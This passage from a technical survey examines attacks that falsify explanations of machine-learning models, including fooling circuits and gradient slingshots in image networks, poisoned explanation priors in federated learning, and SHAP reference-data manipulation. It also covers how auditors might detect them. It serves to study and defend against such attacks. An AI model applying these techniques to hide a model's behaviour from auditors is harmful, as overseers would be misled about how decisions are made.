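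Schnoor and colleagues are more concerned about the other set, the random pictures, because analysts choose them rather arbitrarily. They described an attack that works directly on activations. It searches for a direction along which the derivatives for each class's images have the sign the attacker wants, and they used it to shift the derivatives of three classes in a ResNet-18. They call this a worst case, and it doesn't show how easily a developer could find ordinary photos with the same effect.

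### Changing the picture of a unit

Feature visualisation describes a single unit. The analyst starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If the resulting picture shows feathers, the analyst concludes that the unit detects feathers. The picture is a global explanation because it is supposed to describe the unit's response to any input.

The images produced during feature visualisation look unlike photographs at every step of the optimisation, so they have the same weakness as the off-distribution points used to compute partial dependence (PD) plots.

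Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this with what they call a fooling circuit. They took a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to donuts, and added a detector *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. A new unit *A* combines them:

$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F - k(1-E))$$

The constant *k* is larger than any activation of *D* or *F*. The first term is zero for a photograph, so *A* equals *F*, and the second term is zero for a synthetic picture, so *A* equals *D*. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. With a small change to the circuit, the researchers could make a unit display the Mona Lisa. They replaced the visualisations of all units in the last layer of InceptionV1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

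Their second method needs no detector. Synthetic pictures usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

Both methods add parts to the network, which an auditor who knows the standard architecture could notice. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by retraining the existing weights. They assume that the attacker knows roughly where the analyst's search starts. Along the route from there to a target picture *t*, they train the unit's activation to follow

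$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert t - q\rVert^2$$

where *q* is the current picture and *C* and γ are constants. The gradient of this function is γ(*t* − *q*), so it always points at the target. With step size ε, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. This proof covers only the plainest form of the search, but the attack also worked in tests with the random shifts and rotations that analysts add to get clearer pictures.

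A second part of the training objective keeps activations on real images close to the original ones. In one test, the researchers changed a ResNet-50 so that visualisations of its "wolf spider" unit would show a Dalmatian. The new visualisations showed the dog's eyes and fur but not the whole composition. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. When the researchers put too much weight on the false picture, accuracy collapsed and the picture got worse.

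Large networks are easier to attack. Across 16 networks trained on small images, the attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest and by only 2 to 5 in the widest.

Visualisations can also mislead without an attack. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether visualisations in an unmodified InceptionV1 activate the same units as photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, they matched about as poorly as photographs of unrelated classes match each other. The researchers also proved that knowing which images activate a unit most and least generally guarantees very little about its response to other images. If the unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, no prediction method can guarantee a worst-case error below 0.5 for those other images without strong assumptions about the network.

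### Changing which photographs a unit prefers

Analysts often look at the photographs that activate a unit most, alongside or instead of the synthetic picture. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained networks to change which photographs these are. One attack pushes the activations of each unit's top ten photographs towards zero. Another raises the activations of chosen decoy images, in this case of goldfish, above those of all other images. Another term in the training objective keeps the network's final outputs close to the originals.

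In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network, the first attack replaced the top photographs of every unit the researchers displayed. The second put goldfish among the top photographs of many units. Each attack reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The synthetic pictures stayed largely the same, so a unit's synthetic picture could suggest cats while its top photographs showed mostly goldfish.

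This attack changes the units more than a gradient slingshot does. The average rank correlation between a unit's old and new activations was 0.53 after the first attack and 0.65 after the second, so roughly a quarter and a sixth of image pairs, respectively, swapped order. The new top photographs correctly show what the retrained unit responds to most, but they mislead because much of its other behaviour remains from before the retraining.

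Nanfack and colleagues also tried to hide gender bias. They retrained 200 units related to people in AlexNet's second-to-last layer so that activations for men and women had similar distributions. The photographs that activated these units most became more balanced, and for one unit the ratio of the smaller group to the larger almost doubled. The network's decisions changed much less, so an auditor who looked only at the photographs would have overestimated the improvement. For the class "baseball player", the gap between men and women in how often the network recognised true examples fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. For "bridegroom", the gap in how often the network predicted the class fell proportionally more, from 2.7 to 1.9 points.

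### Attributions for real images

The part added by the silent filters has the form max(0, *z*). For photographs, *z* is below zero, so the part's output and slope are both zero. The gradient for a photograph is therefore exactly the same as before, and so is any explanation computed from gradients alone. The same holds for the fooling circuit as long as the detector's output stays at 1 when the photograph changes slightly. The effect on LIME and SHAP is harder to predict because they typically blank out parts of an image, and the detector might misclassify the result as synthetic.

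Geirhos and colleagues compared the manipulated networks' predictions with the original's, but not their attributions. On 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet categories, the network with silent filters always made the same prediction as the original, and the one with the fooling circuit did so 99.5% of the time. On 5,878 images of objects outside those categories, the predictions matched 100% and 98.6% of the time, respectively. These results support the calculation but don't replace a comparison of heatmaps.

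No such calculation covers the gradient slingshot. Its training objective preserves activations on real images but not gradients, and the retraining attacks on saliency maps showed that a network's gradients can change while its outputs stay the same. In their main experiments, Bareeva and colleagues measured accuracy, activations and the similarity of pictures, but not attributions. Nanfack and colleagues also measured outputs and rankings rather than attributions. Whether these two attacks change heatmaps is therefore an open question.

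An unchanged attribution can still mislead if the picture used to identify a unit or feature has been falsified. Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector that wrongly classified every assault rifle as harmless. Before the attack, the visualisation of the relevant feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced a "no weapon" decision back to this feature would have discovered the fault. After the attack, the visualisation showed a penguin, although the feature detected rifles as well as before and the detector made the same error. A correct attribution would assign the feature the same contribution to the decision, but the auditor would conclude that the network had detected a penguin.

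About 91 of the 100 photographs that activate this feature most were the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, but the top photograph now showed a Dalmatian. An auditor who compared the synthetic picture with the top photographs could therefore have noticed a conflict after a gradient slingshot or the attack by Nanfack and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lower threshold for the silent filters would let a developer change the top photographs too. They did not test this variant, which would presumably alter the network's behaviour on those photographs.

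### Learned features in language models

Researchers now describe large language models in similar ways. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then label each feature, usually based on texts that activate it. The label is a global description, while the list of features active for one text is a local one.

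Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked local explanations, in this case the concepts that an autoencoder reports for a given input. In most of their scenarios, tiny changes to the input changed these concepts without notably affecting the language model's own activations. The labels and both networks stayed the same, but Li and colleagues regard robustness to such changes as part of a label's accuracy. If someone can activate a feature labelled "legal text" with a slightly altered recipe, the label does not fully describe when the feature is active. This is evidence that labels can be unreliable, but not that a developer could falsify them as Bareeva and colleagues falsified the picture of the rifle feature.

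## Shared explanations poisoned in federated learning

Analysts usually compute global and local explanations from the same model, but some systems use a global explanation to help produce the local ones. In these systems, falsifying the global explanation can change the explanations individuals receive even if the decision-making model stays the same. One such system is a recent method for federated learning, in which several organisations train a common model without pooling their data.

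### Training and explaining a common model

Suppose ten banks want a common credit model but can't share their customers' records. A central server sends the current model to each bank, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own customers and returns the new parameters, but not the records. In FedAvg, the standard method, the server averages the parameters and gives more weight to clients with more data:

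$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is client *i*'s parameters, $n_i$ is its number of records, and *n* is the total number of records. The server sends out the new model, and the process repeats for many rounds.

Nobody in this system holds a full dataset from which to compute a global explanation. Each client can explain decisions using its own data, but because their customers differ, two clients may give different reasons for identical predictions. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, xFedAlign, to make these explanations agree.

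In xFedAlign, each client also trains a small surrogate to imitate the common model on its own data, and it computes explanations from this surrogate. For one prediction, it raises the inputs from zero to their actual values and adds up the surrogate's response to each feature group, which may be a single pixel or several related columns. With a linear surrogate, like the one in the paper's main experiments on images, a group's share of the explanation is

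$$e_j(x) = \frac{|w_j z_j(x)|}{\sum_k |w_k z_k(x)|}$$

where $w_j$ is the surrogate's weight for group *j* and $z_j(x)$ is the group's value for this input. The shares add up to 1, but they don't show whether a group raised or lowered the output.

The client averages these shares over its data, separately for each class that the model can predict. It keeps the *k* largest, rounds them, adds random noise for privacy and sends this summary $s_i$ to the server. For each feature group, the server takes the median of the clients' reports, then rescales the medians to add up to 1:

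$$\Pi_j = \frac{\text{median}(s_{1j}, \ldots, s_{Kj})}{\sum_k \text{median}(s_{1k}, \ldots, s_{Kk})}$$

The result, Π, is the shared explanation, which Wasif and colleagues call the Global Explanation Prior. The server sends it to all *K* clients, and each client then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{surrogate}} + \beta\, JSD(s_i \,\|\, \Pi)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second rewards the surrogate for imitating the common model. The third penalises the client if its explanations differ from the prior. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69:

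$$JSD(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to Wasif and colleagues, the third term adjusts only the surrogate, not the common model. An attacker who changes the prior can therefore change an honest client's explanations without changing its predictions.

### Ten banks, two of them malicious

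Suppose each bank's summary divides importance among income, debt and age, and an honest bank reports 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two malicious banks want to hide the role of age, so they assign all the importance to income.

If the server takes the mean, income's share rises to (8 × 0.2 + 2 × 1)/10, or 0.36, and age's share falls to 0.40. If it takes the median, neither share changes, because the middle values still come from honest banks.

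The median protects less well when honest banks disagree. Suppose half of them report 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, while the other half report 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If all ten are honest, the mean and the median are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If one bank from each half turns malicious and reports 1 for income, the sorted income reports are four of 0.1, four of 0.3 and two of 1, so the median for income rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

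| Shared explanation | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest banks | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Two malicious banks, mean | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Two malicious banks, median, honest banks agree | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Two malicious banks, median, honest banks differ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the last case, the median lowers age's share as much as the mean does. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes a similar weakness in some earlier robust methods of combining model updates, which do worse when clients' data differ.

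*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the statistical guarantees for medians hold only when the share of malicious clients is limited. While malicious banks are a minority, each median stays within the range of the honest reports. If the honest banks agreed, age's share would fall to 0.25 with five malicious banks out of ten, and to zero with six.

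### From the shared explanation to one applicant

Suppose an honest bank's surrogate has weights of 0.20 for income, 0.30 for debt and 0.50 for age. The server uses the mean, so the poisoned prior is 0.36, 0.24 and 0.40, and training moves the bank's weights halfway towards it, to 0.28, 0.27 and 0.45. For an applicant whose feature values are 2, 1 and 0.5, income's share of the explanation rises from 42% to 53%, while age's share falls from 26% to 21%. The common model still gives the applicant the same score.

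How far the weights move depends on β and on how much the move would worsen the surrogate's imitation of the common model. The imitation term barely penalizes shifting weight between closely correlated features. SHAP values, gradients and ICE curves computed directly from the common model would not change if the malicious banks falsified only their summaries.

The effect can also build up over time. In the next round, the honest bank computes its summary from a surrogate that has already moved towards the poisoned prior, so even the honest reports behind the new median are slightly distorted. Even without an attack, an honest bank with unusual customers is under similar pressure to conform. Similarly, *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that robust aggregation of model updates can weaken the influence of legitimate but unusual clients.

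### The attack and its measures

Wasif and colleagues describe malicious clients that see their own data and the prior but not other clients' summaries. The attackers want to maximise

$$\lambda_1\,\Delta\text{Top}@k + \lambda_2\,\Delta\text{EDI} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\text{Acc} \le \delta$$

The first quantity is the share of the *k* most important feature groups that differ between clean and poisoned explanations:

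$$\Delta\text{Top}@k = 1 - \frac{|\text{Top}_k(\text{clean}) \cap \text{Top}_k(\text{poisoned})|}{k}$$

The paper averages this share over clients and classes. The second quantity is the rise in the Explanation Drift Index (EDI), the average divergence between the clients' summaries and the shared explanation:

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{1}{KC}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C} JSD\big(s_i^{(c)} \,\|\, \Pi^{(c)}\big)$$

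where *C* is the number of classes. ΔAcc is the loss of test accuracy, which the attackers must keep below a limit δ to avoid attention. In the experiments, malicious clients reported summaries that overweighted a fixed feature group whatever their data showed, while keeping their own task loss within a tolerance.

The drift index is a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded because it measures disagreement, not error. It would be zero if every client adopted the poisoned explanation. Wasif and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreement shrinks from round to round, but the proof would apply equally to growing agreement on a false explanation. It also assumes that the median never moves by more than the average change in the clients' reports, which is not always true. If three clients report 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle one changes to 0.6, the median moves by 0.1 while the average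 change is only about 0.03.

### Results on handwritten digits

The researchers measured accuracy and explanation quality on eight datasets, including brain scans and card fraud, but tested poisoning only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Eight clients trained for 15 rounds, and each summary kept 128 of the 784 pixels. The table compares xFedAlign with FedAttr-Agg, a simpler method in which the server averages the clients' explanations. Each figure is the mean of five runs.

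| Malicious clients | Top pixels changed, FedAttr-Agg | Top pixels changed, xFedAlign | Rise in EDI, FedAttr-Agg | Rise in EDI, xFedAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 20% | 38.3% | 1.6% | 0.0039 | 0.0016 |
| 30% | 38.3% | 21.1% | 0.0074 | 0.0049 |
| 40% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 0.0113 | 0.0087 |

xFedAlign resisted the attack well at 20%, partly at 30% and, judged by the top pixels, not at all at 40%. The paper's main results give average changes of 12% for xFedAlign and 23% for FedAttr-Agg when the clients have similar data. These match the averages over all the attack levels, including a run without malicious clients, so they obscure the point at which the protection fails. When the clients' data differed, the average for xFedAlign was 16%, which fits the ten-bank example.

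The failure at 40% is surprising, since a median should tolerate any minority. Incomplete summaries may explain it. A pixel outside a client's top 128 counts as zero, so a pixel that only three of eight clients list has a median of zero. If two of the other clients are malicious and also list it, five clients report a positive value and the median becomes positive. Rounding may also matter, because 40% of eight clients is 3.2, and if the experiment rounded up, half of the clients were malicious.

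The privacy noise makes the results harder to interpret. If a summary's entries add up to at most 1, as the formulas imply, the 128 retained entries average no more than 0.008. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, more than ten times that average. Unless the software rescales the entries first, the prior would be mostly noise.

### How much of the change came through the prior

The experiments show that explanations changed under attack, but not that the shared explanation caused the change. One comparison method computes explanations separately at each client and shares none of them, yet 38.3% of the top pixels in its explanations changed. The attack must have changed those explanations another way. The threat model also allows malicious clients to train on altered examples, which would affect the common model, and the averages over clients include the malicious clients' own explanations.

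A separate test without attackers gives better evidence of a causal link. Wasif and colleagues varied β, the weight of the alignment penalty, and kept the other settings fixed. The drift index fell from 0.0925 with no penalty to 0.0841 at the usual setting of 0.2, and to 0.0793 at 0.4. The shared explanation therefore seems to have a modest influence on the clients' explanations. Repeating this test under attack, and measuring only honest clients, would show how much a poisoned shared explanation distorts their explanations.

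The paper gives no accuracy figures for the attacked runs, so it's unclear how the attack affected accuracy. It also doesn't compare the mean with the median inside xFedAlign. FedAttr-Agg uses a mean, but it lacks xFedAlign's noise, surrogate and alignment penalty, so its worse results can't be attributed to the mean alone.

The median may also be hard to use in practice because xFedAlign is meant to protect privacy with secure aggregation. *CQSA* (2026) explains that secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' reports, which limits the server's ability to detect malicious ones. A server can compute a mean from a sum, but not a median. To use a median, the banks would have to reveal their individual summaries to the server or use a more complex cryptographic protocol that computes medians. With ordinary secure aggregation, two malicious banks out of ten would have the full effect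 shown for the mean.

### Other attacks on explanations in federated systems

Poisoned training data can instead affect explanations through the shared model. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients altered the colours of their training images. For each image, they searched for the change in hue, colour balance or contrast that most altered its Grad-CAM heatmap without changing the predicted class. They then trained on the altered images and sent ordinary-looking updates to the server.

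After 50 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the heatmaps' structural similarity to those of a cleanly trained model was 0.63 with 10% malicious clients and 0.32 with 50%. At least 98% of predictions were unaffected. The distortion grew with longer training, as similarity with 10% malicious clients had been 0.75 after 20 rounds. But the study did not compare two cleanly trained models, whose heatmaps would also differ somewhat, so part of the change may be ordinary variation. The new heatmaps may also accurately explain the poisoned model.

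Riya and colleagues compared ways of combining updates. Similarity was 0.55 with ordinary averaging and 0.67 with either a median or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. The median combines model parameters rather than explanations, and it gave only partial protection, probably because the malicious updates looked much like honest ones.

*BAPFL* (2025) describes an attack with a structure closer to xFedAlign's. In the systems it studies, clients share the average internal features of each class, called prototypes, and the server averages these into global prototypes that guide every client's training. Poisoned prototypes from malicious clients therefore distort the training of honest clients. The attack changes the models' internal representations rather than their explanations, but it shows that a falsified shared average can affect honest clients.

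Sometimes the server combines clients' reports into the explanation of a single prediction. In *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues have each client compute SHAP values for the same case, and the server averages them. The server can give more weight to clients with better explanations, but each client assesses the quality of its own. The researchers did not study attacks, but false reports could distort the average. If two of ten banks falsely report zero for age and the rest agree on its attribution, a plain average shrinks that attribution by a fifth. If the two also claim twice the quality of the others, they get a third of the total weight, and the attribution shrinks by a third.

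Clients can also manipulate scores that divide credit among participants instead of features. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) had one of ten clients attack by adding artificial training examples from classes it lacked. In one test, its share of the credit rose from 5% to 17%, which moved it from last place to second. Because the shares add up to 1, the honest clients as a group lost the credit that the attacker gained. The shared model's accuracy also rose from 76.8% to 77.6%, which suggests that the attacker may have deserved some of the extra credit. A standard filter for unusual updates identified the attacker less often than random guessing would have.

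## Which attacks target global explanations, and which changes reach individuals

Most researchers who falsify explanations aim at local ones. Baniecki and Biecek list 25 attacks in their survey, two of which only use explanations to work out whose records were in the training data. The table sorts the other 23 by what the attacker changes and which kind of explanation the attack targets.

| What the attacker changes | Local only | Global only | Both |
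|---|---|---|---|
| A single input | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference data or concept pictures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| The model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The model and data together | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The explanation itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 1 |

None of these 23 attacks changes a model to falsify a global explanation, but such attacks do exist. Xin and colleagues substituted a model to flatten PD plots, and Geirhos, Bareeva, Nanfack and their colleagues altered image networks to change the pictures that describe the networks' units.

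The count also depends on how the survey categorizes attacks. It puts the two papers by Aïvodji and colleagues on fair-looking rule lists in a separate table of attacks on fairness metrics. Counting them here would raise the number of replaced explanations from one to three. The survey also labels attacks by their intended target, so a label may omit other explanations that changed. The survey lists the detector by Slack and colleagues as a local attack, while Mia and Pritom list it as an attack on both local and global SHAP.

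Later surveys found a similar imbalance. *A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and concluded that only a few attacks target global methods. Noppel's 2026 thesis lists 47 attacks, counting variants separately, with 23 of them in a table of attacks that alter inputs. All five attacks it lists from 2025 and 2026 alter inputs, and some also alter the training data or the model. But the thesis concentrates on local explanations, so it can't show how rare global attacks are.

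Work from 2025 and 2026 added at least three kinds of global attack: changing how features are encoded, searching for misleading concept directions, and poisoning a shared explanation in federated learning. The encoding attack in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* is neither purely global nor purely local. Its auditor checks how often protected features seem important in individual explanations, so the attacker changes those explanations to falsify the overall picture.

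### Perturbing a single input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, described what Baniecki and Biecek believe was the first adversarial attack on an explanation method. It starts with an image *x* and looks for a small change δ that alters the heatmap *I* as much as possible without altering the predicted class:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

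The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately and was 8 in the paper's examples, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker can choose the measure of change, *D*. One version takes importance away from the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the heatmap's centre of mass, and a third concentrates importance in a region of the attacker's choice. The algorithm calculates which way to adjust each pixel to increase *D*, makes a small adjustment, and repeats this 300 times. It keeps the image with the most altered heatmap among all those produced that still have the original class.

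Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 ImageNet photographs, using plain gradients and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In their illustrated examples, the heatmaps shifted to parts of the picture a person would consider irrelevant.

The attack works because a typical neural network is roughly made up of many linear pieces, and its slopes change abruptly where two pieces meet. For example, the model $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has two pieces. At the input (1.00, 0.99), its output is 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 0), so only the first feature seems to matter. Raising the second feature by 0.02 changes the output to 1.01 and the gradient to (0, 1), so only the second seems to matter.

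Altering one image's heatmap has almost no effect on a global average. Ghorbani and colleagues scale each heatmap so that its scores add up to 1. Two such heatmaps can differ by at most 2 in total, so altering one image out of *n* changes the average heatmap by at most 2/*n* in total. With 10,000 images, that is 0.0002.

An attacker who perturbed every image could shift the average heatmap more, provided that the changes all pulled the heatmaps the same way, such as towards one corner. If each heatmap moved in whatever direction was easiest, the shifts would partly cancel out. The attacker would also need control over all the images in the audit, which a developer might have but someone who submits a single picture doesn't.

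Researchers are still making single-input attacks easier to carry out. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a network's predictions and explanations, not its weights. If the network classifies a picture as a dog, with cat as its second choice, the attacker finds a picture that the network confidently classifies as a cat. The attacker then faintly blends that picture's most important pixels into the dog picture in a single step. The attack changed explanations more than random noise of the same strength did, especially in a transformer, a newer type of network.

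These attacks may be much weaker on tabular data. Mia and Pritom tried an earlier attack of this kind on 50 cases from each of four cybersecurity datasets. It succeeded in 8% of cases on one dataset and in none on the others, and took up to 22 hours per dataset. They reimplemented the attack because the original code was unavailable, so their version may account for some of the failures.

### Why reference data suits global attacks

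Brown and Kvinge falsified a global score by changing the pixels of concept pictures only as much as a typical single-input attack changes its input. The auditor had only 40 pictures per concept, and each one influenced the concept explanation of every zebra photo. An attacker who wants to change a global explanation therefore does best to alter something that many local explanations share.

Every SHAP attribution depends on the shared reference data. *VARSHAP* (2025) treats this dependence as a flaw in a method meant to describe a model's local behaviour.

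Suppose a bank explains 100,000 applicants' scores by comparing them with 100 reference people. Altering one applicant's record may completely change that applicant's attributions, but these make up only 1/100,000 of the global average. Altering one reference person's record can change all 100,000 applicants' attributions, because each is an average over 100 comparisons, including one with that person. The reference record therefore has 1,000 times as much weight in the global average. A developer who alters it also doesn't need to retrain the model or change anyone's decision.

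### What each attack changes for individuals

The table compares eight families of attack. Its entries apply when the company uses the same falsified data, model or description for individual explanations as for the audit. If the company uses the originals for its letters to individuals, the letters do not change. "Measured" means an experiment recorded the answer, and "derived" means the answer follows from how the explanation or attack works. Gradients, ICE curves and SHAP values here are those of the model that makes the decisions.

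| Attack family | Predictions change? | Gradients change? | ICE curves change? | SHAP values change? | Reason given to the individual changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reference data | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Yes (measured) | Yes, if based on SHAP (derived) |
| Selected sample | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Yes (derived) | Yes, if based on SHAP (derived) |
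| Substituted model | For a minority (measured) | Rarely (derived) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
| Fine-tuned model | For a minority (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (derived) | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) |
| Replaced surrogate | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Yes, if it quotes the surrogate (derived) |
| Altered concept examples | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Yes, if it refers to the concept (derived) |
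| Poisoned shared prior | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | No (derived) | Yes (derived), by an unknown amount |
| Single-input perturbation | Class stays the same (measured) | Yes (measured) | Unknown | Yes, for images (measured) | Yes, for that input only (measured) |

A substituted model rarely changes gradients because it returns the original outputs for most real people and for inputs very close to theirs. The exceptions are people whom the detector mistakes for artificial inputs and people at the edge of the region it flags. The answer for ICE curves under fine-tuning is inferred from Dimanov and colleagues' PD plots. PD plots average ICE curves, and these averages changed considerably, so the individual curves must have changed at least as much on average.

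The answers for the poisoned prior assume that malicious clients falsify only their summaries and don't also poison the common model. Wasif and colleagues provide some evidence that predictions then stay the same. When they varied the weight of the alignment penalty without an attack, the common model's accuracy hardly changed, but they didn't report whether individual predictions changed.

For images, the SHAP result for single-input perturbations comes from DeepLIFT SHAP, the approximation that Pesce and colleagues used.

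### Three patterns of propagation

Two attacks that change SHAP values can affect individuals very differently. An attack that changes a global explanation may leave local explanations unchanged, shift everyone's by the same amount, or change some people's much more than others'. The effect depends on both the attack and the local explanation, so one attack can have several of these effects at once.

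An attack doesn't affect a local explanation that doesn't use what the attacker changed. For example, ICE curves don't change when the reference data is altered, nor do the model's SHAP values when the attacker supplies a false rule list. Even a change to the model may have no effect. The silent filters that Geirhos and colleagues added to an image network changed the pictures of its units but left the gradients for ordinary photographs identical.

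Uniform propagation occurs when someone changes the SHAP reference data of a model without interactions. For a linear model that gives feature *j* the weight *w*, the attribution is

$$\phi_j(x) = w\,(x_j - r_j)$$

where $r_j$ is the feature's average in the reference data. Changing $r_j$ shifts everyone's attribution by the same amount. The bank's sample of young applicants had this effect on age, raising every applicant's attribution by 12 points.

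Mia and Pritom's retest of biased sampling probably produced the same pattern. They used logistic regression to detect network intrusions and tried to hide the role of a yes-or-no feature, whether a connection had failed logins. The feature's average importance reversed direction. SHAP's linear explainer uses the formula above, so if they explained the same connections before and after the attack, the feature's attribution must have shifted by the same amount for every connection.

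Such a reversal can occur without changing the sign of any individual attribution. Suppose *w* is 1 and 15% of the explained connections had failed logins. If the share of connections with failed logins in the reference data rises from 10% to 20%, the average attribution falls from +0.05 to −0.05. But the attribution falls from +0.9 to +0.8 for each connection with failed logins, and from −0.1 to −0.2 for each one without.

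The retest results were less consistent when other explainers were used. With the tree and kernel versions of SHAP, the protected feature's importance stayed about the same while the importance of other features changed.

Interactions make propagation uneven. In the model $x_1x_2$, with independent features and a mean of zero for $x_1$, the attribution is

$$\phi_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1\,(x_2 + \mu_2)$$

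where $\mu_2$ is the reference mean of $x_2$. If an attacker moves this mean from 1 to −1, as in the earlier worked example, each person's attribution falls by their own value of $x_1$. It falls by 2 for someone with the value 2, falls by only 0.1 for someone with 0.1, and rises by 2 for someone with −2. Its sign reverses for people whose $x_2$ is between −1 and 1 (unless their $x_1$ is zero), and for nobody else.

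Attacks on models can also affect individuals unevenly. When the motor insurer substituted its model, only the ICE curves of drivers with long-held licences changed. Fine-tuning can have a more uniform effect. Dimanov and colleagues used it to push gender almost to the bottom of the gradient ranking for nearly everyone, although the size of the change varied between people.

### Testing the survey's claim

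Baniecki and Biecek write that "fooling global explanations may manipulate local explanations in the process". They cite three attacks, and the claim holds to a different extent for each.

The strongest support for the claim is Baniecki and Biecek's own attack on SHAP, which alters the reference data and targets both local and global attributions. The biased sampling attack by Laberge and colleagues also supports it. They reported global values, but the averaging inequality implies that the individual attributions behind those values also changed.

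The misleading rule lists by Lakkaraju and Bastani are much weaker evidence that attacks on global explanations change local ones. The lists described a whole model to law students and gave no explanations to the defendants it assessed. A court that quoted one of the rules would give a defendant a false reason, but explanations computed from the model would stay the same.

The survey's table lists two other attacks on global explanations that the survey doesn't cite for this claim. The concept attack by Brown and Kvinge does alter concept explanations of individual images. The attack on PD plots through altered reference data is the clearest counterexample, because it leaves every real person's ICE curve unchanged.

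Pachl and colleagues repeat the claim, but they cite the same three attacks, so their survey doesn't add independent evidence. They go further in their notation, where they define an attack on a global method as one that changes the explanation of every input. That would make it true by definition that such an attack reaches everyone. The definition also doesn't fit their own examples well, since three of the five attacks they cite there alter data, not the explanation method.

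Baniecki and Biecek also make the reverse claim, that attacking local explanations may affect a model's behaviour globally. Attacks that fine-tune the model fit this claim. Mia and Pritom tested one, Makrut, which aims to keep a model's yes-or-no decisions while changing the scores that LIME uses. They list it as a local attack, but in the intrusion data, the protected feature's average LIME relevance fell from 0.35 to 0.14. The model's F1 score also fell from 82 to 77 out of 100, so some decisions must have changed.

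Attacks on local explanations don't always change global ones much. Nine attacks in the survey, half of those that target only local explanations, perturb single inputs. They leave the model unchanged and barely affect an average over many inputs. The backdoors that Noppel and colleagues built also change the average little unless many inputs contain the trigger, because they otherwise affect few explanations.

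## Detecting manipulation by comparing global and local explanations

An auditor who has a company's global explanation and a sample of its individual ones can check whether they agree. If the company falsified only the global one, they probably won't. If the bank hides the importance of age in its ranking but not in its letters, 100 letters are enough to make the conflict obvious. The auditor's estimate from those letters would usually be within 0.7 points of the true importance of 4.8, while the ranking puts it at zero.

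But a company can pass this check by falsifying both levels, and an honest company can fail it.

### Why consistent explanations can be false

Suppose the bank again adds 5,000 euros to every debt in its reference data and uses the altered data for both the ranking and the letters. Propagation is uniform here, so every attribution for debt rises by 10 points and the differences between applicants stay the same. If the auditor averages the attributions in the letters, the result matches the published figure, because the bank calculated that figure from the same attributions. The auditor therefore could not detect the change by comparing the explanations with one another.

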